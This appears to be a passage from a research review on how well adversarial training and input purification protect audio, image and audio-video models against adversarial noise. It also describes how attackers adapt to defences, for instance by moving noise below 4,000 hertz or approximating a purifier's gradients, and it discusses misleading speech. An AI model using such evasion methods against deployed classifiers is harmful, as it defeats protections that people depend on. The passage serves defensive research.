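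In tests where the attacker had full access to the classifiers, the methods based on adversarial training did 10.9 points better than the other defences. Zhang and colleagues' version beat the next best by 2.28 points on Kinetics-Sounds. This lead may partly reflect the choice of test, since they trained their classifiers against the same kind of attack they used to compare the defences.

The paper does not give the perturbation budget or the trained classifiers' accuracy on unaltered clips, and it reports performance under attack as success rates on graphs. Readers therefore cannot tell how much the training reduces accuracy on unaltered clips, or how much more noise an attacker would need.

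### Robustness beyond the training budget

Adversarial training gives no guarantee against perturbations larger than those in the training clips. If a model resists perturbations up to ε but fails at 2ε, the attacker needs at most 6 dB more noise. Training should therefore cover perturbations at least up to the level where people start to notice them. Because of masking, no single limit matches that level throughout a clip.

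In image models, robustness can extend beyond the training budget, but often not far. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) tested models that answer questions about images. Two existing image encoders, trained with a budget of 4/255, had only limited robustness at 8/255. Encoders trained on a very large collection of altered images and captions did much better. Building them into the language model raised accuracy under strong attacks by an average of 11.7% over earlier defences.

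Malik and colleagues also found that adversarial training lowered performance on both clean and attacked images when they applied it to a language model with an ordinary image encoder. It helped only when the encoder was already robust. Developers of audio-video models might face the same problem with two encoders, but these experiments did not include sound.

For sound, *Adaptive Compression and Targeted Perturbation* (2026) reports results for a fake-speech detector at two budgets. The table shows equal error rates, meaning the error rate at the threshold where the detector misses fakes as often as it flags genuine speech.

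| Attack | Ordinary detector | Defended detector |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.19% | 0.53% |
| Standard, budget 0.002 | 11.42% | 3.81% |
| Adapted to the defence, budget 0.005 | 22.10% | 7.93% |

The adapted attack puts all its noise below 4,000 hertz, where the defence offers less protection. Even with a budget 8 dB larger, it caused fewer errors in the defended detector than the standard attack caused in the undefended one. An attacker may therefore need to raise the budget by more than 8 dB to cause as many errors in the defended detector. This is a rough estimate, because the two attacks differ in method as well as budget, and a better attack with a budget of 0.005 might cause more errors.

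### Purification

Unlike adversarial training, purification leaves the model unchanged. According to *De-AntiFake* (2025), audio purifiers either transform the recording, for instance by filtering or compressing it, or use a generative model to reconstruct it. Transforming the recording is easier but less effective than reconstructing it.

Compression discards detail that people are unlikely to notice, which may include some of the perturbation. Resampling a recording from 16,000 to 8,000 samples per second and back removes everything above 4,000 hertz. An attacker who expects this can put the perturbation at lower frequencies.

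Kim and colleagues took a similar precaution when they protected speech from talking-head generators. Their method penalises noise at moments and frequencies where the speech is weak, so most of the noise ends up where the speech is strong and a filter cannot easily remove it without damaging the speech. Lip-sync confidence was 5.66 for unprotected speech and 1.33 for protected speech. For protected speech, it rose to 2.25 after spectral filtering and to 3.49 after WavePurifier, a diffusion-based purifier. Kim and colleagues tested only one noise limit, so the results don't show how much louder the noise would have to be to fully survive either defence.

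Diffusion purifiers such as DiffPure mix random noise n into the input x before a diffusion model cleans it:

x′ = √a · x + √(1 − a) · n

*Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026) describes several versions of this method, including one that chooses the amount of noise separately for each recording. More noise hides more of the perturbation, but also more of the original recording.

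For example, if x and n have equal energy and a is 0.99, the random noise is 20 dB quieter than the recording. The noise is then 10 dB louder than a perturbation with an SNR of 30 dB, but 10 dB quieter than one with an SNR of 10 dB. Random noise alone has little effect on the attacked model, so most of the protection comes from the diffusion model, which replaces fine detail with detail typical of clean recordings.

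According to *NADD* (2026), existing diffusion purifiers often add little noise in order to preserve clean inputs, which limits their protection against strong attacks. This limit may be acceptable for a defence that only has to stop unnoticeable attacks, because the purifier would remove the quiet perturbations and people would notice the loud ones.

Defences still degrade clean inputs. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that simple filters and JPEG compression change clean images little, while diffusion purifiers change them more. It also found that purifiers usually smooth a perturbation away but rarely restore the model's original response. Diffusion also takes a lot of computation, which *Keep It Real* (2025) calls a major drawback. This would be a particular problem for long videos.

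A purifier can also remove information that the model needs. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) warns that a purifier designed to keep speech intelligible may erase the faint traces that reveal synthetic speech. A speech purifier might similarly remove a distant siren or a creaking door as noise, even if an audio-video model needs those sounds.

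Attackers who know about a purifier can try to compute noise that survives it. If its gradients are unusable, they can approximate them by assuming that it returns its input unchanged. This approximation works well for simple filters but poorly for diffusion models, which change the input more. *FlowPure* (2025) notes that researchers have still often overestimated the robustness of diffusion purifiers, because the many random steps can make gradients unreliable and cause a weak attack to fail.

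Random changes to the input can also protect a model from attackers who don't expect them. Malik and colleagues found that strong random transformations of an image raised an ordinary model's performance under attack from near zero to about the level of robust models. The attackers knew the model's parameters but didn't know that its user would transform the image, so the protection against better-informed attackers would be at most this strong.

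### Why very noisy attacks can seem to survive

A purifier may remove the adversarial noise but leave a recording the model cannot use. If the noise is nearly as loud as the speech, the purifier can remove much of the speech too. A talking-head generator then produces weak mouth movements, so the attack appears to have survived.

One attack in the *SyncBreaker* study added noise at an SNR of only 1.08 dB and lowered lip-sync confidence from 6.01 to 3.70. Spectral subtraction, which estimates the noise and subtracts it, lowered the score further to 2.66. Zhang and colleagues attribute such results to the loss of useful speech. The random-noise control suggested earlier would also work here if the evaluator purifies the noisy speech in the same way.

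An attack whose noise has almost as much energy as the speech isn't stealthy, because the noise is easy to hear. A study that reports only the score after purification would still rank it among the most durable attacks.

### Misleading speech and conflicting evidence

Filters that remove inaudible noise cannot stop an attack spoken in a voice people can understand. A purifier designed to preserve speech will also preserve a misleading sentence, and might even make it clearer by removing background noise. Jain and colleagues make a related distinction between small disturbances, which input processing can suppress, and untrusted content that a model wrongly treats as instructions.

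The model instead has to estimate how reliable the voice is. Suppose that a clip shows either a cat or a horse, the picture favours a cat by nine to one, and a voice says "horse". If voices in such clips name the right animal 95% of the time, the word favours a horse by 19 to 1, and the combined probability of a horse is 68%. If they are right only 80% of the time, it is 31%. The voice's volume does not change the right answer, provided that the model can make out the words.

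Recent training methods try to teach models when to rely on each stream:

- Chen and colleagues, who built MMA-Bench, fine-tune models on clips with matching sound and picture and on clips where the two deliberately disagree.
- *When Eyes and Ears Disagree* (2025) uses reinforcement learning, with a separate audio-language model supplying evidence about the sound.
- *Don't Let the Video Speak* (2026) addresses models that report sounds because the picture suggests them, such as a siren for a silent police car. It trains only the layer that connects the audio encoder to the language model.

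These methods address ordinary conflicts between sound and picture, and they could have side effects when a model is attacked. For example, a model that learns to give more weight to sound may stop reporting sirens that aren't there but become easier to mislead with speech.

Work on purification for multimodal language models has mostly dealt with images. *CoDefend* (2025), for example, combines diffusion purification with optimised prompts to defend image-text models. No study appears to have tested a defence for audio-video language models across a range of perturbation strengths, so nobody knows how much more distortion an attacker would need to overcome these defences.

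Chen and Ghadiyaram's fine-tuning lowered the target rate from 60.6% to 52.0% at full volume. They could measure how much louder an attack must be to succeed as often as before by repeating their volume tests with the fine-tuned model. The original model's target rate was 32.3% at volume 0.25, where listeners noticed a voice in about 70% of ratings. If the fine-tuned model reached 32.3% only at volume 0.5, the attack would have to be 6 dB louder, and people listening for a voice would almost always notice it.
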